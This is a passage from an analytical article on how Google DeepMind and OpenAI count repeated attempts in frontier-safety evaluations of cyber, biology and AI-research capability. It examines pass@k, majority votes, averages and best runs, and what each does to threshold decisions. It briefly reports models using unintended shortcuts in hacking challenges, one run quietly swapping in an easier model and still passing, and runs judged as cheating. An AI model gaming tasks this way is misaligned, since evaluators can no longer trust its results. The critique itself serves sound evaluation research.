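| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | July 2025 | 30 to 50 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 50 on hard, 32 to 46 on the rest | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75 | | | 11 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved many more challenges than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it also had more attempts. Based on the published ranges, the older model could have had as few as 10 attempts and the newer one as many as 50. By Singh and Singh's inequality, a model that solves 4 of 28 medium challenges with 10 attempts could solve as many as 15 with 50, without being any better at hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14. Extra attempts could also account for the whole gain on the easy challenges. Only the gain on the hard challenges is too large for extra attempts to explain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 and the older model could have solved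 at most about 4 with 50 attempts.

That worst case is extreme, since it assumes that all the medium challenges were about equally hard for the model. If Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 attempts at each challenge, it could have solved at most about 6 of 28 with 50 attempts. My guess is that most of the improvement is real, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish that for the easy and medium levels.

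In the figures as first published, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 27 of 48 challenges, and Deep Think solved two fewer of the hard ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reports that Deep Think improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between the two documents, Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which lowered the older models' scores. Comparing the figures as first published therefore hides the improvement, as it does for o1 and o1-preview.

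Even with equal attempt counts, the comparison wouldn't be like-for-like. Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning at once, so one of its attempts can involve much more computation than one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Gemini 3 Pro: more challenges in fewer attempts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account of Google's method, including an appendix with the number of attempts (N) for each model. Google explains that it raised N for newer models to get a better signal on "difficult, low-probability tasks". It also warns against strict comparisons between models, because Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts, longer runs and better tools than earlier generations.

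The warning about attempts holds for only some of the older models. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts per challenge, more than the Gemini 2.0 models or Deep Think but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 200. Google evidently ran Gemini 2.5 Pro more times after the July report, which gives 30 to 50.

This matters for the main result, a rise from 6 of 12 hard challenges solved by the Gemini 2.5 models to 11 of 12 by Gemini 3 Pro. Google doesn't specify which 2.5 model solved six, or whether that was before or after the challenges got harder. If it was Pro or Flash in the new runs, the older model had more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro and still solved fewer. If the six is the July figure, the older model had an easier set of challenges. Deep Think had solved four with 50 attempts, and by the same inequality, 75 attempts could have raised that to at most between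 five and six.

Luck is also an unlikely explanation. Even if both models had a 50% chance of solving each of the 12 challenges, the newer one would have solved at least five more than the older one only about 3% of the time.

The other differences are harder to dismiss. Google gave the older models 40 steps per attempt and Gemini 3 Pro more, but did not report the new limit. Only Gemini 3 Pro had a web search tool, a tool for reading long files, and Python on Windows machines. The challenges are not public, so a search shouldn't turn up the solutions, but some require writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and information about those is easy to find online. The tools may therefore explain part of the jump. That hardly matters for judging how dangerous the model is, since an attacker would also have a search engine.

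Two of the 11 solves used shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved both as intended. They kept both solves in the count. Without them the score would be 9 of 12, still well above six.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, which put it over the alert threshold for cyber. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the threshold in spring 2025 by solving 4 of 12, though under an earlier version of the framework. In these reports, Google doesn't say how many challenges a model must solve to reach the threshold. If there is a fixed number, raising N makes the threshold easier to reach, which errs on the side of caution.

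To show that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the critical level, Google used a second set of 13 challenges, which simulate whole attacks with several stages. The model completed none of them, but the strength of that result depends on the number of attempts. If the model failed all 75 attempts at a challenge, its true success rate on that challenge could still be as high as 4%, compared with 26% if it failed all of ten attempts. The appendix gives 75 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't make clear whether that covers the new set, whose results Google called preliminary.

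### Counts give way to a threshold in 2026

Google DeepMind's card for its next flagship, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026), contains no cyber counts. According to the cyber entry, the model is more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The same table includes figures for the manipulation and machine learning research tests, but none for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

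Gemini 3 Pro had left only one hard challenge unsolved, so the count on that set could hardly have increased. Google must have seen the improvement in the multi-stage challenges, in success rates or in some other test, but outsiders can't tell which. Google refers readers to a separate methodology page for its general benchmarks and to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its safety evaluations. That report came out three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro and has no results for it. Google DeepMind describes its model cards as summaries of the full results in its safety reports, but in July 2026 its list of safety reports still had only the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

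The card contains one useful comparison, between Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think mode. After accounting for the cost of running the model, Google DeepMind found that it did considerably worse at cyber tasks with Deep Think than without, and that even a large computing budget brought no sign of greater capability. Cost is a better basis than attempts for this comparison, since equal attempt counts made Deep Think look better than it was in 2025. But the card omits the figures, so readers can't see how large the difference was.

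In October, Google returned to a full-length document with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The places to look for Argon's attempt counts are the chapter on cybersecurity and the separate section on elicitation, the methods that testers use to get a model's best performance. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, whose newest entry dates from 5 November, lists Argon but has no separate card for Gemini 4 Carbon, the stronger model that Google opened to selected users in late October. Gemini 4 Neon came out after that entry, on 18 November.

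## Biology results: averages, majority votes and a mislabelled measure

Pass@k is the main measure in the hacking results but rarely appears in the biology sections of system cards. Most biology tests are questions with no flag to confirm which answer is right, so one correct answer in 12 tries is of little use. Developers mostly report an average over attempts, a majority vote or a graded score. The one biology table that OpenAI labelled "pass@10" almost certainly contains averages too.

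### September 2024: 200 trials and 32 votes

OpenAI tested o1-preview on long-form questions about biological threats, which require free-text answers, and plotted its average accuracy over 200 trials at each of five stages of creating a threat. A version of o1-preview without safety training graded the answers against a rubric. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI looked for a pass rate above 20%, or twice GPT-4o's rate, on this test. Averaging suits a threshold this low, which would be far too easy to reach at pass@12.

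For three multiple-choice tests, OpenAI used consensus@32, a majority vote over 32 answers. These are the scores after safety training:

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 108 | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

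A majority vote normally marks each question right or wrong, so most scores are whole numbers of questions. All three models got 12 or 13 of the 33 cloning questions right, and 40 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI wrote that o1-mini did non-trivially better than GPT-4o on tacit knowledge, but its best version, which had no safety training, was only two questions ahead.

Two scores are exceptions. Before safety training, o1-preview scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA (80.5 out of 108) and 69.1% on tacit knowledge (about 41.5 out of 60). The most likely explanation is that a tied vote earned half a point, since 32 answers can split evenly.

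As with the capture-the-flag challenges, the model version tested affected the score more than the details of the vote did. The final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, answering eight or nine more questions correctly than the near-final version in the table.

### How consensus@32 faded out

In the December 2024 o1 card, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to short written answers, which rarely match closely enough for a majority vote. OpenAI doesn't mention consensus@32 in the text on the biology tests in that card or later ones. In the o3 card of April 2025, OpenAI added a general note on how it calculates confidence intervals for pass@1, and repeated it for GPT-5. The biology text for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 gives neither a measure nor a number of attempts. OpenAI probably stopped using majority votes between September 2024 and April 2025, but it doesn't mention the change in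 the cards.

The scores for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, suggest that OpenAI now reports an ordinary pass@1 averaged over three runs. The model's score on the open-ended ProtocolQA is 41.36%. No whole number of correct answers to the 108 questions gives that percentage, but 134 successes in 324 attempts does, which would mean three attempts per question. The score that OpenAI adjusts for refusals, 45.37%, fits the same total. This is an inference, and partial credit in thirds would produce the same numbers.

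OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow. It calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each question, which leaves out most of the error that comes from using only a few questions. Astra's 63.33% on the tacit-knowledge test is 38 out of 60, and a different set of 60 similar questions could easily change the score by 6 percentage points.

Variation between runs seems to be smaller. SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes biology tests, ran GPT-5's reasoning version ten times on each of its question sets, and OpenAI reported the mean and standard deviation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 scored 41.4 ± 1.7%, against 42.0 ± 0.9% for o3. The standard deviation ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points across the five sets, so a single run would have given roughly the same results.

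Question format can matter much more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of the virology test. When the model had to pick one correct answer, o1 and o3 both scored 59% in OpenAI's tests. When SecureBio required every correct answer and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling and hidden a 9-point improvement.

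### One model against which experts?

OpenAI has used several human baselines to interpret its biology scores. On the tacit-knowledge test, the median PhD expert scored 57% and the 80th-percentile expert 63%. The experts' consensus, the most common answer to each question, scored 80%. o1-preview scored 66.7%, which was better than most individual experts but well below the consensus.

Comparing the 66.7% with the median expert isn't quite fair, because the model's answer was chosen by a vote among 32 answers, while each expert answered once. The experts gained 23 points from pooling their answers. The model presumably gained less, since 32 answers from one model tend to share its misconceptions, while experts have different gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI reported no average for the same runs, so how much voting raised the model's score is unknown.

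Comparing the vote with the expert consensus favours the experts, because it sets one model's repeated opinion against the pooled knowledge of many people. This makes it harder to conclude that a model is dangerous, even though the comparison looks more balanced.

The cleanest comparison is between a model's average score and individual experts' scores, because both reflect one attempt per question. Majority voting is still useful for estimating what a user could get out of the model, since asking 32 times costs almost nothing and few novices can consult even one virologist. For that purpose, comparing a voted score with a typical expert's is reasonable, as long as readers know that the model had 32 tries.

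In another 2024 OpenAI test, biologists compared a model's long-form answer with an expert's and chose the better one. OpenAI drew each expert answer at random from the three that had scored highest, which favoured the experts. Even so, o1-preview without safety training won 72% of the comparisons on accuracy.

The labels on the baselines have also changed. For the open-ended ProtocolQA, on which OpenAI tested 19 PhD scientists, the consensus baseline was 57% in the o1 card and 54% in the cards from o3-mini to GPT-5.4. The Astra card labels the same 54% as the 80th-percentile expert score, which is a different measure. The newer label seems more plausible because free-text answers have no obvious "most common" version. The label on the virology test's 22.1% baseline also changed, from the median expert to the mean.

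Astra's results on the four tests for OpenAI's High level show how much depends on the choice of baseline:

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold | What the threshold represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | 80th-percentile expert |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | 80th-percentile expert |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | consensus of experts |
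| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound, since a model trained to decline risky questions may know the answers. On the tacit-knowledge test, this adds the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60, and Astra exceeds the threshold only because of it. If OpenAI had set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score (63%), as in the other three tests, Astra would have just reached it without any adjustment.

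The adjustment is far larger than any plausible effect of averaging or voting. It also makes models hard to compare, because more refusals raise a model's adjusted score without any increase in its knowledge. OpenAI attributes most of Astra's large jumps on some tests to safety training.

### The table labelled "pass@10"

In the o1-preview card, OpenAI also tested whether models could use online biology tools. The three tasks were running a protein-structure tool, looking up an entry in a public genetic database and placing a DNA order. Some models worked through a browser harness from Ranger, a software-testing company. The table is titled "Success Rate over 10 Rollouts", but each column is headed "pass@10".

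The two labels contradict each other. With ten runs of a single task, pass@10 can only be 0% (no run succeeded) or 100% (at least one did). The table includes 10% and 20%, which are ordinary averages of one and two successes in ten runs.

The mislabelled table appeared again in the OpenAI card for o1, with new entries of 17% and 83%. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI dropped "pass@10" from the column headings but kept it in the sentence below the table, and added several entries of 92%. None of the new figures can be an average of ten runs, which would have to be a multiple of 10%. All of them fit 12 runs:

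| Model | Task | Printed | Runs that fit | Pass@10 from the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | protein structure | 10% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Ranger | database look-up | 20% | 2 of 10 | 100% |
| o1 with Ranger | database look-up | 17% | 2 of 12 | 98% |
| o1 | database look-up | 83% | 10 of 12 | 100% |
| o3-mini with Ranger | database look-up | 92% | 11 of 12 | 100% |

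The 12 runs are inferred from rounded percentages, since OpenAI states ten runs throughout. Twelve is the smallest number of runs that produces all three new figures, though o1's two entries would also fit six. The older models' results are the same in all three cards, so OpenAI probably ran only the newer models 12 times and did not update the caption.

On its own, the 83% could mean that o1 succeeded in ten of 12 runs or in only one. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives a pass@10 of 83% for a single success in 12 runs. But the other entries include 17% and 92%, which can't be pass@10 scores from 12 runs, so the 83% must mean ten successes.

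Someone who trusted the pass@10 label would conclude that o1 had about a 16% chance of completing the look-up on a single try, when it actually succeeded about five times as often. If OpenAI had reported pass@10, the fine-tuned GPT-4o would have scored 100% on the protein-structure task after one success in ten tries. OpenAI's conclusion in September 2024 that models couldn't yet automate this kind of work makes sense only if the figures are averages.

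The averages also have problems. o1-preview completed the look-up in all ten runs after safety training and in none before it. That difference is too large to be chance, and safety training shouldn't teach a model to search a database, so the two versions probably ran with different setups. The o3 card has no such table.

### Graded scores for the Critical level

OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns help to experts and fully automated work, don't produce pass rates. In the four tests OpenAI used for Astra, the model predicts the outcomes of experiments and is scored on how closely its predictions match the real results. To count repeated attempts, OpenAI would have to average their scores or take the best one.

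On one test of protein function, Astra scored 0.40 and a variant trained not to refuse scored 0.35. OpenAI put the higher score in its table. Taking the better of two model versions makes little difference here, because the threshold is 0.60, but it would matter for a model close to the threshold.

The newest tests move further from pass-or-fail scoring. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. An estimate can be well or badly calibrated, but it isn't a success or a failure, and retries would only show how much it varies. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and 21 results are too few for it to be much more than that.

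### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Reed and colleagues reviewed the biology and chemistry results in three reports from spring 2025, covering o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard with 28 criteria. The criteria include whether developers report a representative statistic (such as the mean or maximum), a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

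Reed and colleagues credit Anthropic for giving each test its own threshold. A threshold is easier to interpret when readers know how the developer combined the attempts, especially on short tests. One of the tests for Opus 4 has 33 private questions on biological weapons, so each question is worth about 3 percentage points. Suppose a model gets the same result every time on 22 of the questions, whether right or wrong, and has an even chance of answering each of the other 11 correctly. Its score would have a standard deviation of about 5 points from run to run, and the best of five runs would on average be about 6 points above the mean, enough to lift a model over a nearby threshold.

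The same issue matters more in tests where the model designs something, because a tester might count a target as solved if any attempt works. On a DNA-design task that included the safety screening used by DNA suppliers, SecureBio instead reported an average score of 0.579 ± 0.024 for a version of GPT-5 without refusals, against 0.493 ± 0.028 for o3. If a score like this is a share of targets, an any-attempt rule would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

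Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report included labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, which the OpenAI and Anthropic reports lacked, but left out the human scores that both of them gave. It compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that 2.5 Pro was better than its predecessors but not whether any of them was good. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the six tests, the model was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

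Reed and colleagues point out one mismatch that remains in the improved chart. The virology experts took the harder version of the test, which required them to find every correct answer, while Gemini took the single-choice version. Gemini's lead on that test is therefore partly due to the format.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card of February 2026 has no biology figures to compare, just as it has none for cyber.

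### Trials with people have no k

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help. A human uplift trial measures this directly by comparing the results of people who do a task with the model's help to those of people who do it without. OpenAI uses its question scores as a stand-in for such a trial and writes that further laboratory uplift studies could change its conclusion about Astra.

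A trial like this has no k because its unit is a person, who learns something from a failed first try and so can't start afresh. Each participant can also ask the model as many questions as time allows, so retries happen within a single result. The time limit restricts these retries somewhat as k does in an automated test, but nobody can convert one into the other.

Adding participants only makes the estimated difference between the groups more precise, whereas a larger k raises a model's pass@k. Suppose that 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 10 points with a standard error of about 6, so it could well be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the same rates would give a standard error of about 2 points.

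OpenAI probed o1-preview by having six biology experts use it for a week, and all of them found it significantly useful beyond the internet. This was much less than a trial, and no group worked without the model, so the result shows only how helpful it felt to the experts.

An automated score can't be compared directly with an uplift result. Astra's 56% on virology questions, against 31% for a strong expert, doesn't mean that a novice with Astra performs like an expert. The novice still has to ask the right question, recognize a good answer and carry it out by hand. Automated scores are useful for ranking models that took the same test, but measuring how much a model helps real people requires a trial. OpenAI has been acting before evidence of uplift was conclusive. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help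 a novice, and described the decision as precautionary.

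## Autonomy and AI research results: one attempt, many attempts and the best run

A model could also cause severe harm without a malicious user, by acquiring money and computing power for itself or by speeding up the development of stronger models. OpenAI tests for this mostly with programming and machine learning tasks. In its o1 system cards of September and December 2024, it counted attempts at these tasks in five different ways.

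| Test | Tasks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interview, coding | 18 problems | pass@1 and pass@128 |
| Research engineer interview, multiple choice | 97 questions | consensus@32 |
| Agentic tasks | 3 main tasks and their simpler sub-steps | success rate over 100 trials |
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 software issues | pass@1, with five tries at a patch |
| MLE-bench (December only) | 75 data science competitions | pass@1 and pass@10 |

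The interview questions come from OpenAI's own question bank. For the coding problems, OpenAI reported pass@128 because each problem includes its unit tests, so anyone can check an answer before submitting it. This measure is very generous, since a problem that the model solves in 2% of its attempts scores about 92%. OpenAI used pass@1 when it compared models in the text. On that measure, o1-preview before safety training was 15 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o, equivalent to fewer than three of the 18 problems. By April 2025, OpenAI was reporting near-perfect coding scores for o3 and o4-mini and judged the test saturated.

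The multiple-choice scores support the guess, based on the biology results, that a tied vote earns half a point. With 97 questions, o1-preview's 76.8% after safety training works out to 74.5 points, and o1-mini's 73.7% before safety training works out to 71.5. GPT-4o's 59.8% and o1-preview's 80.4% before safety training work out to whole numbers, 58 and 78.

For the agentic tasks, such as setting up a server that runs another AI model, OpenAI plotted plain success rates. According to a footnote in both cards, it plotted the higher of two pass rates for each o1 model, one from before safety training and one from after. This is reasonable because o1-preview often refused one of the sub-tasks after safety training, and a refusal hides what the model can do. But taking the higher rate inflates the scores slightly. If two versions both succeed half the time, the higher of their 100-trial results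 will be about 3 points too high on average.

As with the pass@30 results on Anthropic's hacking tests, counting a task as solved after one success would have amplified grading mistakes, so averaging was safer. In several runs, the model had quietly replaced the AI model the task specified with an easier one, and the run still passed. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of runs, 100 trials will include at least one false pass 87% of the time.

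In the GPT-4.5 card of February 2025, OpenAI gave one overall score on the agentic benchmark for each version of the model, 40% after safety training and 25% before. Safety training shouldn't make a model better at configuring servers, so the two versions probably differed in some other way too.

### What pass@1 meant on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has always called its score on SWE-bench Verified pass@1, but has described the calculation in three ways.

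In September 2024, OpenAI gave the model five tries at a patch, but its wording left unclear whether a wrong patch counted as a failed try or only an unusable patch did. In December, OpenAI specified that it scored each issue by the share of non-empty patches that were correct, and that an issue counted as unsolved if every patch was empty. From o3-mini on, OpenAI used its own scaffold and averaged over four tries per issue.

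Suppose a model makes five tries at one issue and produces two empty patches, two wrong ones and one correct one.

| Rule | Score on this issue |
|---|---|
| Solved if any try is correct | 100% |
| Submit the first patch that isn't empty | 33% on average |
| Share of non-empty patches that are correct (December 2024) | 33% |
| Share of all tries that are correct (the rule from o3-mini on) | 20% |

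The second and third rules have the same expected score, which is consistent with OpenAI's figures for the final o1-preview, 41.4% in September and 41.3% in December. If the September rule had counted an issue as solved when any of five tries was correct, the two figures could match only if the model solved every issue either always or never. OpenAI therefore almost certainly counted a try as failed in September only when it came back empty, which makes the September score a fair pass@1 apart from its treatment of empty patches.

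Leaving out empty patches can raise a score but never lower it. If a fifth of a model's tries are empty and half of the others are correct, it scores 50% instead of 40%. OpenAI doesn't give the share of empty patches, but it noted that the error rate "does not significantly impact results" in its new scaffold, "unlike Agentless", the older one. This suggests that errors were common enough to matter with Agentless. The old rule measures something slightly different from success on one try, though it is defensible because anyone can see that a patch is empty and ask again.

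Averaging over four tries makes the score more precise without biasing it up or down. With 477 issues and four tries at each, the noise from run to run is at most about 1 point.

In the o3 card, OpenAI reported a best result of 71% for a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. Older models stayed on the Agentless scaffold, with which o1 scored 40.9%. The new averaging rule can't explain any of this 30-point gap, because the old rule was more lenient. The change in scaffold could explain a good part of it. OpenAI designed its own scaffold for repeated editing and debugging, so a model can correct its mistakes within a single try. The Agentless runs had no tools for executing code or editing files. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from the model rather than the tools.

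It is unclear which setup produced GPT-4.5's 38%. OpenAI wrote that it used Agentless for all models before o3-mini and the new scaffold for o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. GPT-4.5 came out after o3-mini but isn't among the models listed for the new scaffold.

As with the cyber tests, the choice of model version affected the score at least as much as the counting rule did. The near-final version of o1-preview that OpenAI used for most of its tests scored 28.4%, 13 points below the final version and below GPT-4o's 33.2%.

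### MLE-bench: level at one attempt, 13 points apart at ten

In MLE-bench, the model enters past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The model being tested gets a graphics processor and usually 24 hours, and succeeds if its entry would have earned at least a bronze medal. OpenAI reported both pass@1 and pass@10 in the December 2024 card.

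OpenAI found that o1-preview won a medal in 37% of the 75 machine learning competitions when it had ten attempts. With the same number of attempts, the newer o1 won a medal in 27% before safety training and 24% after it. With fewer attempts, the two models performed about the same, so o1-preview's lead depended on how many attempts they had.

The o1-preview model earned medals in roughly 28 competitions and the final o1 in roughly 18. Luck is unlikely to explain this gap of ten, which would be more than three standard deviations even if 15 of the competitions had been coin tosses for each model.

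The more likely explanation is that o1-preview's successes were spread over more competitions, so retries raised its score more. For example, suppose one model has a two-thirds chance of a medal in each of 12 competitions, and another always wins a medal in four and has a 10% chance in each of 40 others. Both have a pass@1 of 11%, but the first model's pass@10 is 16% and the second's is 40%.

Which of these models is more worrying depends on whether the user can tell which attempt is best. Pass@10 is calculated as if someone picked the best entry using the hidden test data. A machine learning engineer doesn't have that data but can set aside some of the available data and compare the ten entries on it, which usually works fairly well. So pass@10 is a reasonable guide to what a company with plenty of computing power could get out of a model, and it is more realistic here than it would be for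 a research idea that takes months to check.

Repeated attempts also take a lot of machine time. Ten 24-hour attempts at each of 75 competitions come to 18,000 hours, or more than two years, for each model tested.

Two months later, in the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI defined the measure as "bronze pass@1 or pass@n" without specifying n, and reported that o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and deep research (OpenAI's web research agent) all scored 11%. The 11% is most likely pass@1, since o1 had scored 24% with ten attempts in December. A tie at pass@1 isn't evidence that the models are equally capable, as the o1 and o1-preview results had just shown. Deep research also ran in a different scaffold from the other three.

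By the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI had cut the test to 30 competitions, each with under 50 gigabytes of data and under ten hours of running time. GPT-5.4 did significantly better than the models it was compared with, but OpenAI's text gives neither k nor the number of attempts. If the model makes a single attempt, each competition is worth 3.3 percentage points. The 11% from 2025 can't serve as a baseline, because the cut removed the largest and longest competitions, and the remaining 30 may not be typical of the original 75.

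### Single attempts in 2025

OpenAI mostly chose a single attempt for the benchmarks it added in 2025. One of these, SWE-Lancer, consists of freelance software jobs with real payouts totaling $500,800. In some jobs the model writes code, and in others it chooses the best of several proposals. OpenAI gave the model one attempt per problem, reported pass@1 and the money the model would have earned, and warned that "there may be significant variance between runs".

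Payouts make this worse, because a few high-paying jobs count for more than many low-paying ones. In February, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 had earned $144,500 on the choosing tasks and had beaten o1. In April, it wrote that o1 remained the top earner on those tasks with $137,125. Presumably it left GPT-4.5 out of the April comparison. If it didn't, the two statements conflict, and the most likely explanations are different runs or a change in the test. Some differences are too large for any of this to matter. In April, o4-mini earned at most $14,250 on the same tasks, and OpenAI traced many of its failures to a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

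PaperBench tests a model on reproducing 20 AI research papers from scratch. A rubric divides the work into 8,316 small items, and the score is the share of available credit the model earns. OpenAI reports pass@1 here too, but it means the average grade on a first try, because no paper is passed or failed as a whole. o4-mini scored 24%, o1 23% and o3 18%.

The 8,316 items make these scores look more precise than they are. All the items for one paper come from one run, so a model that misunderstands the paper's method early on will lose many of them together. If a model's grade on a single paper typically varies by 10 points from run to run, its average over 20 papers would vary by about 2 points, and the difference between two models by about 3. On that assumption, o4-mini's lead over o1 is noise, and its lead over o3 is only suggestive.

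OpenAI also asked models to reproduce code changes that its own employees had made. o3 succeeded on 44% of these and o4-mini on 39%. The scores for GPT-4o and o1 in the same chart came from earlier cards, before OpenAI fixed a grading error that affected a minority of the tasks. OpenAI estimated that the fix would add 1 to 5 points to older models' scores. As with Anthropic's Cybench grader, the error made older models look weaker than they were, so the chart slightly exaggerates progress.

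### Eight per cent of twenty questions

OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed an OpenAI team for more than a day. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI wrote that it graded each solution by pass@1 and that GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score so far, 8.33%.

One attempt at each of 20 questions can only produce multiples of 5%. A score of 8.33% requires at least three attempts per question, with five successes in 60, unless answers could earn partial credit in thirds. Three attempts would match what OpenAI did on CVE-Bench and, apparently, on the biology questions for GPT-6 Astra, so this was probably its standard practice for pass@1 in 2026.

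Five successes in 60 attempts could come from as few as two questions or as many as five, so the pass@3 score would have been between 10% and 25%. This difference matters because a model that can solve a quarter of the problems within three attempts is more useful to a research team than one that keeps solving the same two.

OpenAI used the low scores on this test as part of its case that GPT-5.4 was below the High level, which it defines as matching a capable mid-career research engineer. Four months later, with GPT-5.6, it dropped the test after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. More attempts can't solve an impossible problem, so pass@1 and pass@k both understate a model's ability. If five of the 20 problems were impossible, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 11% of its attempts at the other 15. That is still low, and the conclusion about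 GPT-5.4 probably stands, but the error favored a less cautious conclusion.

### From passes to rewards in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 cards

By the GPT-5.4 card, pass@1 was the only one of the five conventions in the o1 cards that OpenAI was clearly still using for these tests. It had dropped the interview questions, along with pass@128 and consensus@32. OpenAI introduced a new suite with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and used it again in the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's code-change test, by then called Monorepo-Bench, was close to saturated. In four of the five new tests, a run earns a graded score or has to beat a baseline, so the choice is now between the average run and the best one, rather than between one success and several.

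The exception is a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, which is exactly 32 of 41. A whole number of bugs is consistent with one attempt at each bug, or with counting bugs solved at least once. Averaging three attempts could also produce a whole number, but only if the total number of successes happened to be a multiple of three. OpenAI wrote that the score was below its indicative threshold for High, but didn't give the threshold. If it was 80%, solving one more bug would have been enough to reach it.

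In the NanoGPT test, the model gets one graphics processor and tries to reduce the time a small language model takes to train to a target quality. The reward is the share of the baseline training time saved, from 0 to 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline.

The choice of statistic matters for rewards like this one. Suppose five runs speed up training by factors of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12.

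| Statistic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Best run | 12× |
| Mean of the speed-ups | 4× |
| Median run | 2× |
| Mean reward of 0.43, converted back to a speed-up | 1.8× |

All four figures are valid. The best run is the relevant figure for a lab that can try five times and keep the fastest program, which is easy to identify here by timing. The mean reward is the most sensible summary of what one run is likely to save. It is low because rewards bunch up near the top of the scale, so going from a fourfold to a twelvefold speed-up adds only 17 points. The mean of the speed-ups is the least robust of the four because one exceptional run accounts for more than half of it.

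Comparing a model with the human record raises the same problem as comparing a voted answer with a single expert. The record is the best result anyone has achieved, so a model's average run would have to be extraordinary to match it. A model whose average is below the record may still beat it in some runs.

PostTrainBench Lite gives an AI agent five hours to improve a small open-source language model on a given benchmark. A reward of 0 means the result is no better than the starting model, and 1 means it is as good as a professionally tuned version. OpenAI limits rewards to this range, so a run that makes the language model worse scores 0 instead of a negative number. This raises the average of an erratic agent. If one run closes 30% of the gap to the tuned version and another widens it by 30%, the average reward is 0.15 instead of 0.

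OpenAI also gives 0 to any run that a judge model classifies as cheating. Cheating in one of five runs therefore lowers an agent's highest possible average by a fifth, but it would not lower a best-of-five score if another run went well.

MLE-Bench Revised, the newest form of the Kaggle test, moves some of the repeated attempts inside the run. The model can submit up to three entries for each of the 72 problems and sees its score on the hidden test data each time. Unlike in pass@3, the model can use each score to improve its next entry. For a model that uses feedback well, this probably raises scores more than three separate blind attempts would. It also lets the model choose its entry using the same data used to grade it.

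OpenAI then converts the result into a percentile by ranking the model's ordinary solution among a range of strong solutions, which a harness produces using extra computing power. A score of 40% means that the model did better than 40% of those solutions, not that it won medals in 40% of competitions. If OpenAI rebuilds the reference set with a stronger model, every score will fall even if the models being scored perform the same as before.

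Combining such tests makes the result even harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on OpenAI's internal self-improvement suite. If this is an average across the suite, it mixes a share of bugs fixed, a share of training time saved and a percentile. The gain is good evidence that Sol is better at the work, since OpenAI presumably scored both models the same way, but it doesn't measure a 16-point rise in a success rate.

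These details have started to matter for decisions. In the GPT-6.2 card of November 2026, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to assess the High level of self-improvement from those it includes for information. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol didn't. When OpenAI classifies two models from the same launch differently, it helps to know whether the threshold applies to their average runs or their best ones.

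### Anthropic and Google DeepMind: averages, best runs and human experts

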